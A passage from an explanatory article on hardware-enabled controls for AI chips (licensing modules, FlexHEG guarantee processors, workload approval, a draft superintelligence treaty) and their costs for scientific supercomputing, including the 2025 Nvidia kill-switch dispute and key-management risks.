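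In its December 2024 working paper, CNAS gives this kind of limit as an example of what hardware could enforce on exported chips. The stated aim is to keep untrusted buyers from developing advanced AI while allowing them other high-end computing. That would work for simulations small enough to fit inside one group, but large ones also need fast connections between groups.

One proposal that Ansari cites would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 GB per second. Suppose that at each step of a simulation, a chip calculates for 10 milliseconds and then sends 10 MB to chips in other groups. The network of RAMSES, the Cologne supercomputer, carries 12.5 GB per second. At that speed, sending takes 0.8 milliseconds and the whole step takes 10.8 milliseconds. At 1 GB per second, sending takes 10 milliseconds and the step takes 20 milliseconds, which is 85% longer.

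A connection limit could slow physics simulations more than the AI training it is meant to stop, because AI developers may find it easier to adapt. A weather model has to exchange data at every step, while newer AI training methods let distant groups of chips work separately for long periods and combine their results occasionally. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Ansari found no quantitative study of which limits would prevent the largest training runs without harming legitimate supercomputing.

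Repairs and tampering would cause further problems. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so someone would have to authorise each replacement. An attacker might need to tamper with only a few chips to pass results between groups.

### Checking the work itself

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would go further by putting a second processor beside each AI chip or small group of chips. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could examine them. A sealed enclosure would protect both. If someone tried to open it, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

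*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how the guarantee processor could enforce rules about workloads. It could keep a running total of the computation that has gone into a model, using the signed receipts that the same authors propose, and block any operation that would take the total past a limit. Under a more ambitious rule, the processor might require regular safety tests during training and stop the run if the model failed one.

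The rules could come from the chip's owner, a government or a group of governments. To make sure owners install new rules and security fixes, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received an update every three months or so.

Enforcing a rule about workloads, unlike checking a licence, requires the device to identify at least something about the program, and identical code can do very different jobs. The designers acknowledge that the device cannot determine how someone will use a result. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer might also avoid a size limit by training several smaller models and connecting them into one system outside the device.

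*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers ways to build FlexHEG into new chips, retrofit it to existing ones, or approximate it by changing firmware and software. One option is to repurpose the network card as the guarantee processor. The designers expect strong physical security and good checking methods to take several years. Ansari says nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor.

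Under the strictest proposal, a verifier approves each workload in advance by signing it if it follows the rules, and a chip will not run a workload without a valid signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "workload approval" and rates it as moderately feasible and two to five years away. The paper also warns that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms, which companies and governments would be reluctant to give.

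The table compares the designs. The times are estimates by each design's supporters and do not include the years that owners would take to replace existing chips.

| Design | What the chip checks | What it blocks | What someone must build | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS security module | Current firmware and, if required, a licence | The whole chip | A hardened module on each chip | Some parts exist; 18 months to 4 years |
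| Offline licensing by firmware | A signed allowance of clock cycles | The whole chip | A firmware update and a licensing office | Detailed design; up to a year |
| Embedded off-switches | A licence for each security block | Essential circuits across the chip | A new generation of chips | Detailed design only |
| RAND's fixed set | Which chips are connecting | Fast links outside the group | Secure limits on links between chips | Fast links exist, but the limits do not |
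| FlexHEG | Rules about the work, a licence, or both | Forbidden operations, or the whole chip | A second processor, an enclosure and checking methods | Concept; several years |
| Workload approval | A signature for each job | Every unsigned job | Probably FlexHEG, plus reviewers | 2 to 5 years |

### What happens to an unknown program

A chip that screens programs needs a default for any program it does not recognise. It can run everything except programs on a blocklist, or refuse everything except programs on an allowlist.

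*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two examples. A chip might refuse to take part in training spread across more than 16 GPUs, or it might train only models that an international authority had approved. The first rule would allow a new physics simulation, but the chip would have to detect training even when somebody had disguised it. An allowlist covering all programs would not require detection, but it would block every new scientific program until somebody approved it.

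The FlexHEG designers try to soften this with basic rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would always allow certain work, even on a chip whose licence had expired. Any program could run on a cluster that was too small to be dangerous and whose outside connections were too slow for it to join a larger one. On larger clusters, authorities could sign particular programs as safe, including common simulations.

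A signed program would be enough for a weather service that rarely changes its model, but a climate scientist who produces 20 new versions a day would need a general licence or a small cluster. The basic rules would also be hard to correct, because an owner who benefited from a loophole could refuse the update that closed it. The authorities would therefore have good reason to be cautious about what they signed.

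FlexHEG could also be set to report on workloads without blocking them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of someone who runs simulations on many AI chips. The chips' receipts for a month could be combined into one signed statement that the chips had done no AI work, without revealing the simulations. Scientists would not have to wait for approval, but the guarantee processors would still have to distinguish simulations from disguised training.

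Another option is to restrict only the parts of a chip that AI uses most. O'Gara and colleagues note that a licence could limit one capability and leave the others alone. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its matrix units, but only about 67 trillion 64-bit operations, the kind that many traditional simulations rely on. If an unlicensed chip lost its low-precision matrix arithmetic, AI training on it would run roughly 15 times slower, while a 64-bit simulation would run at nearly the same speed. Scientists who use AI models would still be slowed down, as would simulations rewritten to use the faster arithmetic. An owner with enough chips could also train AI despite the slowdown.

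### A treaty that covers every supercomputer

The fullest treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft text of an agreement that the United States and China would lead.

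The draft sets its rules for training by the number of operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, using only listed AI techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body makes an exception |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to submit all its training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an official list. The list would cover methods rather than individual files, so a developer would not need a new entry for every small edit. But the developer could change the training procedure during a run only in ways the technical body had approved beforehand.

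The draft requires monitoring of the machine that runs a weather or physics simulation, but does not require anyone to approve the simulation's code. Any cluster with more computing power or accelerator memory than 16 H100s, the equivalent of two ordinary eight-GPU servers, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Scher and colleagues' examples include "every supercomputer" and three eight-GPU servers in the same building, so the rule would reach many university departments as well as national centres.

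Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24. Private owners could keep their data centres, and monitoring would confirm that the chips did only non-AI work or permitted AI work. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. The draft's supporters hope that better on-chip mechanisms would later allow more uses with fewer inspections.

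Even a centre that never trained an AI model would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. A broken GPU would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. The draft also asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers, which would be awkward for supercomputers that combine GPUs with ordinary processors. Scher and colleagues say this rule is not strictly necessary and may not be worth the trouble.

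Biology and weather research would be treated differently depending on the method. A conventional simulation of a protein or a storm would need only a monitored machine. But the draft defines AI broadly, and some scientific models are large enough to need approval. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, trained for about four weeks on 32 TPUs, which could have performed at most about 2 × 10^22 operations in that time. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, enough to fall under the ban. The technical body could make exceptions for medical technology and other activities it considered safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

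Such exceptions are probably better for science than a list of approved programs, because scientists could keep changing their simulations. But they depend on monitoring that can distinguish a simulation from hidden training. For now, the draft relies on inspectors to do this, which is much more practical for a few hundred large sites than for thousands of small ones.

### The dispute over kill switches

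Proposals like these caused trouble for Nvidia in 2025, before anyone had implemented them. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' demands for location tracking, and to claims that Nvidia's chips could already be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor.

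On 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post arguing that its GPUs do not have kill switches and should not. He wrote that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack, and would damage trust in American technology. He also rejected the comparison supporters sometimes make to the feature that lets people erase a stolen phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature and controls it.

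Reber also recalled the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read private data. CNAS had cited it eight months earlier as a warning about bad design. CNAS argues that a well-designed mechanism needs neither a secret back door nor hidden surveillance. A published licensing scheme could meet that standard, because the owner would know about the lock before buying the chip and the regulator would not see any data.

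This answers the objection about secrecy better than the one about a single point of failure. Nvidia can already sign new firmware for its GPUs, but an owner who distrusts an update can usually keep running the old version. A chip that stops unless it receives regular permission takes that choice away. The mining limiter Nvidia imposed was also less of a threat, because it slowed only one kind of program and nobody could use it to shut down a card remotely.

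Another cost, shown by the Chinese regulator's questions, is that buyers may avoid a chip they suspect has a hidden switch. A manufacturer cannot easily prove that closed firmware and circuits do not contain one. Open designs would help, so the FlexHEG proposal calls for an open-source guarantee processor and international inspection of the factories that make it.

### Lost keys, stolen keys and abuse

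Whoever signs the licences must keep the signing keys both secret and available. According to Petrie, a thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie's remedies include backing up the keys in several countries and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences that last for days would also give operators time to deal with a broken connection.

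Another remedy is to require several parties to sign. Suppose five governments hold keys and any three can approve a licence. A thief would need to steal three keys, and the governments could still issue licences if two keys were lost. However, any three governments could shut down the chips by refusing to sign. If all five had to sign, a thief would need all five keys, but any one government could shut down the chips.

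Rare technical faults would matter too, because a large computation often needs all its chips at once. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, a job on 10,000 chips with weekly licences would lose a chip about once a week. A data centre could reduce these losses by renewing early and keeping spare licences, but this would also make stockpiling easier.

Deliberate abuse is a more serious worry. A government that controlled the licences could cut off a foreign weather service during an unrelated trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote disablement, ahead of any technical one, since many states would refuse to give another country that power. Some proposals would share control among several countries, but nobody has worked them out in detail. O'Gara and colleagues add that regulators with too much information and control could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom.

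The FlexHEG designers accept that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, or using the devices only to verify claims, which would give no government a new way to stop anyone's work. They say the proposal assumes AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology. Someone who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the risks of such a system, and even someone who shares it might prefer inspections, which cannot shut down every chip at once.

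### Chips already in use

Most of the hardware designs would work only on new chips, although the FlexHEG designers also consider retrofitting existing ones. While companies developed the mechanisms, factories would keep producing chips without them. Ansari cites an estimate that it would then take another four years for enough new chips to be in use.

The old chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. If the total doubled every year, the chips in use today would provide only a sixteenth of it after four years. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute amount of unmonitored computing power, not its share of the total. Better algorithms would also make the old chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued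 for four years, the old chips could do work that would take 81 times as many of them today.

A firmware update could reach some of these chips sooner, but an owner who wanted to avoid a licence could refuse it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. That might persuade a cloud company that needs new hardware every year. It would have less effect on a university that expects to keep its supercomputer until it wears out, and none on a smuggler who has no warranty.
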